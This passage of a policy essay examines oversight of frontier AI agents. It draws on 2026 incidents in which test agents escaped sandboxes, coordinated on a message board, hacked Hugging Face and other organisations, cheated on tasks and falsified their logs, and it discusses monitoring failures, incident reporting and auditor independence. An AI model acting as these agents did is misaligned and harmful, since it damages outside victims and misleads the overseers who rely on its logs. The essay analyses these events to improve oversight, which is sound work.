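Officials could use such a power against their political opponents, and may already have done so. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the June order was motivated more by the administration's quarrel with Anthropic over military uses of Claude than by the jailbreak. The evidence is circumstantial, and within two weeks the government had also asked OpenAI to limit a model, even though OpenAI had signed a contract with the Pentagon. But the suspicion cannot be dispelled while the reason for the order is undisclosed. Conner imagines a government that gives the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the Democrats. The James Madison Institute fears that officials could demand changes to what a model says before approving it.

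A good statute would reduce this danger. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's emergency orders, and Congress would receive every order. An administration could still try to avoid these limits by citing another security concern and using export controls. Courts also offer only partial protection. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that a federal court in California found in August that one Pentagon designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation, but that an appeals court upheld a parallel designation in September by two votes to one.

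The US Constitution may restrict even an impartial authority. Publishing model weights might count as speech, and American courts are very reluctant to let officials forbid speech in advance. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but recommends that any licensing system protect speech anyway. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. Congress would therefore be wise to define the dangers precisely and guarantee a quick hearing.

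Some secrecy is justified, because publishing the NSA's tests would help developers train models to pass them and might help hackers. But an authority can publish its criteria, deadlines and appeal procedure without publishing the tests. If it stops a model, it could also publish its reasons once the developer has fixed the fault.

Officials may also lack the skill to use the power well. The June order targeted foreigners but also cut off every American user, so the officials who issued it either did not know that Anthropic could not separate the two groups or accepted that Americans would lose access too. The five senators warned that unpredictable interventions would send customers to Chinese models, and noted that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the withdrawal. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues instead for standards that practitioners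 develop from experience, because licensing could end up protecting established companies.

These are good reasons to fund a specialist office and use outside testers, as Amodei proposes, but weaker reasons to have no authority at all, because the government has shown that it will intervene anyway when it is alarmed. The events of June support giving the decision to intervene to people who understand the product.

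Governments also tend to exempt themselves. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. A public authority might therefore stop a company's agent while an army used a similar one without outside checks. Amodei proposes separate rules for the military, including a ban on fully autonomous weapons within the country and a requirement that such weapons respond to court orders. Because armed forces buy models from the same developers, civilian oversight would still catch some faults in military systems, but it would miss any caused by the weapons, data or permissions the military added.

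## Whether developers find and report their own agents' failures

The case for an outside body is weaker if developers already find their agents' failures and report them honestly. The best evidence comes from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic are detailed enough to show who noticed the break-ins and how long it took them.

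### The Hugging Face incident

To test how well its models could hack, OpenAI ran them as agents in sandboxes without its product safeguards, which would have hidden what the models could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents stuck on apparently impossible tasks got onto the internet, shared discoveries on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face to try to pass the test. No human directed the individual steps. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the board and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

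OpenAI's technical report shows that its staff had several chances to stop this:

- **Late May:** an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test, but the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop.
- **5 July:** a second alert followed the failure of an internal server. Staff found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it, shut it down and tightened access. The tests resumed on 7 July.
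- **11 July:** agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face told the public that it had suffered an attack.
- **19 July:** a third alert led OpenAI to investigate. It connected its agents to the attack the next day and said so publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI therefore learned of the break-in nine days after it began, but almost eight weeks after its staff first saw agents misbehaving in this way. The public did not learn of the earlier signs until 26 August, when OpenAI published its full report and Axios published *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, written soon after the first disclosure, reported only that at least a week had passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's discovery.

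The monitoring software worked on all three occasions, but people did not respond properly to the alerts. The leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the importance of the message board that colleagues had noticed in May. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and it is centralising how it handles incidents.

An outside body might not have done better. If a law had required developers to report near misses on their own systems within 72 hours, the deadline New York has set for more serious incidents, a report on the June alert would have been due by 30 June, eleven days before the break-in. But the staff on call did not think the activity was serious enough to stop the test, so they might not have thought it worth reporting.

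OpenAI also found that cheating and unauthorised communication between agents had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. It discovered this only after the attack, when it searched old records using monitoring methods it had improved for the purpose.

Logs of an agent's actions may be unreliable. METR found that agents had researched how to falsify their logs, and that about 7% of the logs it evaluated contained small falsifications. A developer that relies on an agent's log to find misconduct needs another record to check it against.

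The outside investigation was narrow. Three people from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, which limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped check the main technical findings. The investigators' remit excluded the incidents during training, the agents' later takeover of part of OpenAI's network, and OpenAI's response. The published investigation therefore covered how the agents behaved, but not why managers had missed the warnings. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found these limits more alarming than the incident.

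### The UN panel and its critics

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made the incident the subject of its first thematic brief, published on 21 September. In the brief's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel says the immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are not keeping up with what models can do. It is more worried that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Safeguards designed today may fail once agents can understand them and plan around them.

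The summary of *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, says that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. That is an argument for pooling reports even if every developer is honest. The panel did not recommend any institution, however, or estimate how likely a severe loss of control is. It worked from the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research, so it could not show what the companies had left out.

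Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the panel blamed the model for its maker's failures. In their view, the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do and took harmful shortcuts because the company gave them a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and left the rules weak. They think liability law already gives enough grounds to act, without relying on disputed predictions of catastrophe.

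The two explanations overlap more than this suggests, because OpenAI also chose the training that rewarded cheating. Tucker and colleagues also suspect that companies present testing failures as startling machine behaviour because it makes their models look powerful. If so, a frank announcement could be partly advertising. OpenAI did call the incident "unprecedented", but it later admitted that staff had set aside an alert two weeks before the break-in, which does not help its reputation.

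### Anthropic, Meta and other cases

Anthropic began looking for similar failures two days after OpenAI's announcement. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. The company found three cases, the earliest from April, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation.

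Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. In the most serious case, a model reached a company's database containing several hundred rows of real data, and continued after recognising that the company was real. Another model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, including one at a security company. The third model broke into a company's application but stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

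| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's first three cases |
|---|---|---|
| Who noticed | Hugging Face noticed the attack; an OpenAI alert led the company to its own agents | Anthropic, in a review that OpenAI's disclosure prompted |
| Time until the company knew | Nine days from the break-in | About three months or more for the earliest |
| Time until the public knew | Five days for the attack, ten for OpenAI's role | Six days after Anthropic found them |
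| Who investigated | OpenAI with outside advisers; METR and Redwood Research for the agents' behaviour | Anthropic and Irregular, with a review by METR planned |
| What followed | OpenAI shut down the main model, isolated its test systems and expanded monitoring | Anthropic stopped its hacking tests, told the victims it could reach, paused training and built a tool to block escapes |

The six runs behind Anthropic's cases were about one in 23,500 of those it reviewed. Someone reading 1,000 of the runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six, and would have needed to read around 15,400 for a 50% chance. Occasional spot checks, by staff or visitors, are therefore a poor way to find failures this rare. Anthropic found these failures within two days of starting to look, which suggests it could have found the April cases much sooner.

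Other cases are less well documented. Mascellino writes that Anthropic had reported a fourth case by September, and also links OpenAI's disclosures to an incident involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Meta's agents also hacked a company after Meta mistakenly gave them internet access during tests. In mid-September Meta was still investigating and had promised to publish more once it finished.

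The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, describes thousands of OpenAI agents taking over a German programming site and posting more than 18,000 messages there. According to the entry, the EU is investigating and OpenAI has acknowledged failures of transparency. An AI system wrote the summary, which does not represent the OECD's official view, so it is weaker evidence than the companies' own reports. If the summary is accurate, it shows the limits of early disclosure, because OpenAI (2026) said in a July update to its first announcement that its review had so far found no other activity of similar severity or scale.

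Mascellino counted disclosures from three of the six companies that signed the White House accord in September. Google and xAI, which also train frontier models, were not among the three. They may have had no such incidents, or may not have searched their records as thoroughly as Anthropic did.

### Measurements from outside the companies

Before these incidents, developers published little about how their agents behaved. Staufer and colleagues indexed 30 agents on the market at the end of 2025. They found agent-specific safety documents for only four, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Developers may have published more since then.

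Outsiders have tried to fill gaps in developers' reporting by collecting cases. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of these, the agents both exceeded their permissions and engaged in some form of deception. METR gathered the cases for its pilot assessment of four developers' internal agents, published in May, before the Hugging Face incident. They included escapes from sandboxes, so the developers had reason to expect that agents might leave their test environments.

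Recorded complaints from users also rose. The Loss of Control Observatory, which collects reports from the social media platform X, recorded more than 300 cases in July, almost twice as many as in June, according to AInauten's *Sharp rise in incidents of AI escaping users’ control, research finds*. The increase could reflect worse behaviour by agents, more agents in use, or users paying closer attention after the news about Hugging Face.

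Comparisons under the same conditions are more informative. In early December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which records how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios.

| Developer | Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
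| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The spread in cheating rates weakens the argument for leaving standards to each company. OpenAI's score shows that a low rate is possible with current methods, yet two large developers offer models that cheated in more than half of their runs. Those developers may have accepted more cheating in return for lower cost or a faster release, but the people their agents harm had no part in that choice.

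The gap between Google's two models is almost 55 percentage points, larger than the gap between OpenAI and xAI. Knowing which company made an agent is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave, and a certificate for the whole company could mislead customers. A standard would have to apply to each model, and preferably to each product built on it.

Supporters of self-governance can argue that a public ranking may solve the problem without a regulator, because customers can now avoid the worst models. This should help where cheating harms customers, but it will do less for outsiders such as Hugging Face. Even a good score leaves some risk. At OpenAI's rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 8,000 cases of cheating, though ordinary work may prompt less cheating than Gray Swan's scenarios.

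OpenAI's first place also shows that one measure can reveal little about a company's conduct, since OpenAI had the most serious known incident of the summer and then the best score in December. Its changes after July may have worked, or GPT-6.2 Astra may be better at recognising when it is being tested. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also ran on different models with reduced safeguards, and the ranking does not measure how developers treat unreleased models.

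### Whether disclosure shows that self-governance works

OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures support the case for self-governance. OpenAI announced its role a day after discovering it and later published details that embarrassed it. Anthropic's conduct is stronger evidence, because neither of the two victims it managed to reach had noticed anything, so it could probably have stayed silent, at least for a while. It informed them and told the public within a week of finding the cases. Its decision to look also shows that one company's openness can lead another to check its own records without being ordered to.

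The law played little part in the reporting of the Hugging Face incident. Californian officials said that it did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research group GovAI. OpenAI did notify the EU. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the incident reportable under European law but warns that future incidents may not be.

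A less favourable reading is that the companies disclosed these incidents because there were outside victims. Hugging Face had already gone public and, according to The Decoder, contacted the FBI. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI could hardly have kept its role secret for long, so its prompt announcement is weak evidence of its honesty.

The events of early July are a better test. After agents took over an internal OpenAI server, the company told the maker of the software about the flaw but otherwise dealt with the takeover privately. The public heard about it only after the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had announced it at once, other developers might have searched their own records two weeks earlier. Anthropic's April cases were already over, but its reviewers could have found them sooner and the victims could have changed their passwords.

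Some failures without victims do become public. METR's catalogue includes escapes from sandboxes, and The Decoder notes that Anthropic had reported some itself. Developers also describe bad behaviour in documents that usually come out with a new model, but they choose which cases to include, and the release may be months after the event.

The evidence suggests slow discovery more clearly than deliberate concealment. OpenAI failed to connect the warnings it had, and Anthropic did not search until a rival's accident prompted it to. A duty to report would not by itself have changed this, because a company can't report what it has not understood. A duty to regularly search the records of dangerous tests would have been more useful, and a developer could adopt one voluntarily.

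### The missing data

To distinguish between the two readings, researchers would need a full list of each developer's internal incidents, showing when each one happened, was discovered and was published, and whether it harmed anyone outside the company. If a developer had published nine of its ten incidents with outside victims but only two of 50 without, that would support the less favourable reading. Similar publication rates and delays in both groups would suggest that the company reported what it found whether or not anyone else could have exposed it.

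The list would still omit anything the developer had missed. An outside team could estimate that number by searching the same records independently and comparing results. Biologists use this method to count animals they cannot all see:

estimated total = (found by the developer × found by the outsiders) ÷ found by both.

If the developer found 20 incidents, the outsiders found 15, and 10 appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30, so the developer would have missed about a third. If only 3 appeared on both, the estimate would rise to 100. The method assumes that the searches are independent and that all incidents are equally easy to find. Both teams would probably miss incidents that agents had hidden well, so the true total could be higher.

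Nobody has published such a comparison for a frontier developer. GovAI's proposals would provide much of the data for one. GovAI wants mandatory reports to cover near misses and failures during training, testing and internal use, and wants rules on which data developers must preserve. It also suggests trying out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites aviation, healthcare and industrial operations as fields that record near misses alongside accidents, so that investigators can look for patterns as well as causes.

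METR proposes that companies log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests doing a shorter one first to establish the basic facts.

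The figures would also have to include how thoroughly each company had searched. Anthropic reported three cases after reviewing 141,006 runs, while a developer that reviewed none would have had nothing to report. Ranking companies by how few incidents they disclosed would place that developer above Anthropic and give every developer a reason to stop searching.

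## Whether a checker can stay independent of the company it checks

Searching a developer's records is useful only if the checkers are willing to report what they find. Every design for overseeing AI agents, except a state inspectorate, relies on checkers whom the developer pays or gives access, or whom the government licenses to sell their services to the developer. Other industries have used such checkers for decades, and in a few cases researchers have measured how much the arrangement distorts their reports.

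### Routes of influence

The most obvious threat to a checker's independence is the fee, since an auditor who wants repeat work has a reason to go easy on the company paying it. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, warned the US government that AI providers may avoid rigorous auditors in favour of those offering "more superficial exercises". *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem*, a report from the Commerce Department agency NTIA, quotes the warning.

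An evaluator that takes no fee may still depend on the developer for access to unreleased models, and without that access it has little to evaluate. Its staff may hope to work for the developer or have friends there. Its donors may own shares in the developer, which gives the evaluator a reason to avoid upsetting those donors even if it never deals with the developer directly.

These pressures can affect honest people too. Auditors who return to a company tend to check the same things they checked last time, and they may come to see problems as its managers do.

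### The price of an honest report

Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault and knows that reporting it will lose the client, whose future fees are worth *V*. If the auditor hides the fault, there is a chance *p* that someone will find out, and the auditor will then pay a penalty *F*. An auditor who cares only about money will report honestly only if

*p* × *F* > *V*.

If *V* is 100 and *p* is 10%, the penalty must be more than 1,000, ten times the fees at stake. Few regulators can impose a penalty that large. If the harshest penalty is withdrawing a licence worth 500 to the auditor, the expected penalty is 50 and the auditor gains by hiding the fault. Doubling the chance of detection to 20% would raise the expected penalty only to 100, equal to the fees.

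Central assignment and pay reduce *V* instead. If a public body chooses the auditor and pays a flat fee whatever the report says, the company has no fees to take away, so *V* falls to zero and even a small risk of punishment is enough to keep the auditor honest. Adding a bonus for accuracy makes honesty the more profitable choice.

The company can still influence the auditor in other ways. If the hope of a job there is worth 30 to the auditor and the chance of detection is 10%, the penalty must still exceed 300. Many real auditors would report honestly even if they lost something by it, so the formula shows the direction of the pressure but not how many auditors give in to it.

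### The Gujarat experiment

The best measurement comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants must hire private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no audit firm could work for a plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for a false report. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would cost around 40,000 rupees. For 24,000 rupees, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

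The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a reformed system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
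4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at plants under the old system, which allowed a direct comparison.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
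| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' repeat readings that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit on airborne particles, while the engineers found 59% of readings above it. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the reform, so it changed how auditors behaved rather than just attracting more honest ones.

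Average pollution at the reformed plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that difference, and when the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties, made most of the cuts. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

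The researchers tested the four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency despite the repeat visits.

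Gujarat also had two advantages that AI oversight mostly lacks. Engineers could remeasure a chimney's emissions with the same equipment, whereas two experts can honestly disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Plant owners also had reason to fear a bad report, because the regulator had cut off utilities to about one in ten plants in the year before the study.

### Factory auditors

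Large retailers send auditors to their suppliers' factories to look for child labour, locked fire exits and other breaches of their codes of conduct. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied nearly 17,000 of these audits, which one large firm had carried out in 66 countries. They compared audits of the same factory to account for lasting differences between suppliers.

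The average audit found 6.5 violations. When the factory or its agent paid for the audit instead of the retailer, auditors reported 8% fewer, or about 5.9. When the team included someone who had audited the factory before, they reported 4% fewer, or about 6.2. Teams reported about 0.14 more violations for each extra training course.

This is weaker causal evidence than Gujarat's, because who paid was not random. A factory might have been more willing to pay when it expected a good result, although auditors told the researchers that the retailers chose which factories to audit. The effect of returning auditors is easier to trust, since the firm assigned staff mainly by language and availability. But that effect is small, and Gujarat's auditors reported falsely despite a three-year limit on working for the same plant.

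Short and colleagues also cite earlier research that found auditors were more lenient when they faced more competition or could sell the client other services. The same could happen in regulatory markets, where verifiers are supposed to compete. A second study by Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that factories improved more when their auditors were highly trained, especially if the monitoring programme also took a cooperative approach. An audit's usefulness therefore depends on more than the auditor's independence.

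### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the financial crisis, banks that bundled loans into securities paid credit rating agencies to judge how safe the securities were. The agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. This fits the theory that rating agencies favour whoever pays them. But the agencies also relied on models that badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide, so honest mistakes could have produced many of the same ratings.

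Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that help to show whether conflicts of interest or faulty models made credit ratings inaccurate. Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside a single rating agency. The team that monitored existing securities judged them more accurately than the team that issued the ratings, which was closer to the business side, and the gap between the teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. Neither study was an experiment, but faulty models alone would not easily explain why the difference between the two agencies grew with the business at stake.

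The response to the crisis left this incentive largely in place. In 2008 the agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge for their ratings upfront, which made it harder for an issuer to withhold payment over a poor rating, but the issuer could still choose a different agency next time. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

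### Boeing's delegated certification

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft makers certify parts of their employer's aircraft on its behalf. Boeing paid the employees who did this work and controlled their careers. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a committee of the House of Representatives published an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39% of the employees who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure. In 2020, Congress passed a law that gave the FAA more control over who could do this work and set penalties for managers who interfered with it.

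The survey is good evidence of pressure, but it is poor evidence that delegation caused the crashes. There was no comparison group, and the FAA had delegated work on many aircraft that flew safely. Boeing also admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the flight-control software involved in the crashes, and a company can deceive a fully independent inspector too. The closest parallel in AI is a developer's internal audit team. An embedded evaluator has a different employer but relies on the developer's staff for information much as an internal team does.

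### The critics of AI evaluators

METR refuses payment from developers for its risk assessments, which rules out the form of influence that researchers have studied most. In September 2026 Gyges argued that developers could still influence METR in other ways. METR works in a shared research centre, Constellation, that also hosts some staff of AI companies. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw, and Gyges thinks METR would struggle to meet the same standard. Gyges also estimates that METR's free use of developers' models is worth millions of dollars. METR could not easily turn this access into income, but a developer could still harm METR by withdrawing it.

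Gyges also traces the donations behind METR. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI nonprofits, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Coefficient funded the organisation from which METR split off, and METR has since received $10 million from a Coefficient-funded programme at RAND, a research institute. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof.

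In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) makes a similar case against the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Investors in AI companies also fund charities, the charities help set up evaluators, and staff move among all three. One METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce and signed the AI Evaluator Forum letter as a co-founder of AIUC, which insures and certifies AI agents. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel about environmental inspectors with comparable ties to BP and Shell.

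These critics show that the routes of influence exist, but not that any evaluator changed a finding because of them. Showing that would require an evaluator without such ties to examine the same model, similar to the repeat readings in Gujarat. METR has published conclusions that Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed, including criticism of the company's public wording about the pace of research, but readers can't tell from a published report which questions the evaluators chose not to ask.

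A developer's right to block a report makes its evaluator's record even harder to judge. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and its comments led to minor changes but did not alter the conclusions. However, readers see only the reviews that a developer chooses not to veto, so a series of unredacted reports is weaker evidence of independence than it looks. The later terms of METR's embedded work at Anthropic include no veto.

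### The evaluators' policies and replies

METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, sets a demanding test but leaves METR's own staff to apply it. It asks them to imagine publishing every detail of a possible conflict, and to judge whether a reasonable outsider would then have "materially less trust in the assessment".

METR had earlier rejected the role that Gyges says it can't perform. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight, and that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude consisted of informal pilots. This answers the charge that METR always presented itself as a regulator, though less convincingly now that Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors and named METR as an example.

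SecureBio does not let developers redact its results to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. It may withhold dangerous information or protected intellectual property, but it then says whether the missing material affects its conclusions.

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* gives unusual detail about the organisation's funding. In 2025 Transluce received 32% of its revenue from employees of Anthropic and 6% from employees of OpenAI, all in unconditional donations. It took nothing from the companies themselves and has done no paid evaluations. It bars anyone who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in one, from evaluating that developer's systems. But the policy counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for the company when they gave, so these figures would exclude a donation from someone who had resigned a month earlier.

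Transluce now assesses OpenAI, and almost a third of its 2025 income came from people at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. That might make it too harsh on OpenAI as easily as too lenient on Anthropic. The same concern applies to Goodfire, another of OpenAI's assessors, because Anthropic invested in it in April 2025. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the forum's AEF-1 standard would require Goodfire to disclose the stake, if Anthropic still holds it, but would not by itself prohibit the arrangement. It is unclear from the announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

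Bak-Coleman's most useful criticism is that AEF-1 covers only current jobs. Evaluators state whether they "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor, so someone who left the company last month, or who has an offer from it, can truthfully answer no. In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, and the form still recorded no simultaneous employment. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months. METR disclosed the job talks elsewhere, so the standard was more at fault than METR's openness. But even with disclosure, the evaluator had a reason to please a possible employer.

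### Paid evaluators and the White House accord

Anthropic says evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. But it pays Accenture to embed evaluators, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). A firm as large as Accenture will not depend on one client's fee, though the partners who run the contract might care a lot about renewing it. A global consulting firm may also struggle to meet the AI Evaluator Forum letter's condition on other business with the developer.

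The White House accord does not resolve such cases, because it does not define independence or set rules on conflicts of interest. Desai, whose company sells such audits, gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then audits them. The accord does not clearly forbid this. Desai wants auditors to disclose commercial relationships before starting an audit and to submit to independent quality reviews.

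### The remedies, ranked by evidence

| Rank | Remedy | Best evidence | Main difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random assignment, central pay and surprise rechecks, used together | A randomised experiment on 473 plants | Many findings are judgements that nobody can measure again |
| 2 | Payment by someone other than the audited company | Comparisons of factory audits and credit ratings | Evaluators also depend on access and donors |
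| 3 | Regular changes of individual auditors | A small effect in factory audits | Few people are qualified |
| 4 | Licences that a regulator can withdraw | Gujarat's old system, where they were not enough | A regulator must first detect false reports |
| 5 | Disclosure, recusal and waiting periods | No measured effect in any of these cases | Disclosure reveals a conflict without removing it |

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) is the AI proposal closest to the Gujarat reform. It calls for a federal clearing house that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that chose to join, and assign an auditor to each audit. Voluntary membership is a weakness because a developer that feared a strict auditor could stay out, whereas Gujarat's plants had to use the auditor they were given.

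Assigned auditors would also need a legal right to see the developer's records. Without one, the company could still punish an honest auditor by restricting access, and *V* would not fall to zero. The clearing house could also come under political pressure. The Federation of American Scientists itself warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. Choosing auditors at random would make it harder for an official to assign a friendly auditor to a favoured company, although this would help little if only three or four organisations are qualified.

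Rechecks could begin without a new institution. The four organisations assessing OpenAI could each repeat a random fifth of another's tests, if OpenAI agreed. This would work well for measuring how often an agent obeys hidden instructions on a web page, for example. For judgements about safeguards, a second team could write its own opinion from the same evidence before reading the first team's. An evaluator that was always the more lenient of the two would deserve a closer look, though disagreement would not prove dishonesty.

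Separate funding comes second because the evidence for it is consistent but not experimental. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes an independently run fund, since many assessors are small enough to become dependent on the companies they examine. To deal with the conflicts at Transluce, the fund would have to be large enough to replace both fees and donations from developers' employees.

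Rotation is worth adding if there are enough qualified people, but the evidence from Gujarat shows that it can't make up for a bad payment system. The same applies to licences and official grades. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes plans to score evaluators on their qualifications and their financial and managerial independence. The AI Office consulted experts from 19 organisations, chosen partly for their experience of evaluating models, so some may have been advising on their own future grades. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California's governor asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether to require embedded evaluators and set standards for an adequate audit. Such standards could exclude the least independent evaluators,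 but would do little about a false report that nobody rechecks.

Of these measures, disclosure has the weakest evidence behind it, although it takes little effort and critics of AI evaluators drew much of their case from it. The AI Evaluator Forum could close the gap in disclosure about jobs by asking about jobs held in the past four years and any current job talks. A ban on working for a developer soon after evaluating it would do more to change incentives, but it might drive away some of the few people who can do the work.

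## Whether outsiders can see and judge what agents do

Even an honest checker needs records of what agents did and a standard for judging it. In the invented case of the Dutch wholesaler, the victim could trace the login that deleted its orders to a bookkeeping service, but could not see which model had acted, what the agent had read beforehand, or who had switched off the approval step.

### Tying an agent to someone responsible

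*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes technical systems outside the agent that would give outsiders information about what agents do. It compares these systems to traffic lights and speed cameras, which make roads safer however well people drive. One proposal, identity binding, would link the verified identity of a person or company to an agent or its actions, much as a number plate links a car to its owner. The link could be hidden from everyone except authorised parties.

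An agent ID would add information about a single instance, meaning one running copy with its own user, memory and tools. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) compares this to identifying a particular Boeing 747, which also leads to information about other 747s. Instances need separate IDs because two copies of the same model can pose very different risks if only one has permission to spend money. The paper argues that IDs are most warranted for systems that could have a large impact, for example by making payments or contacting real people.

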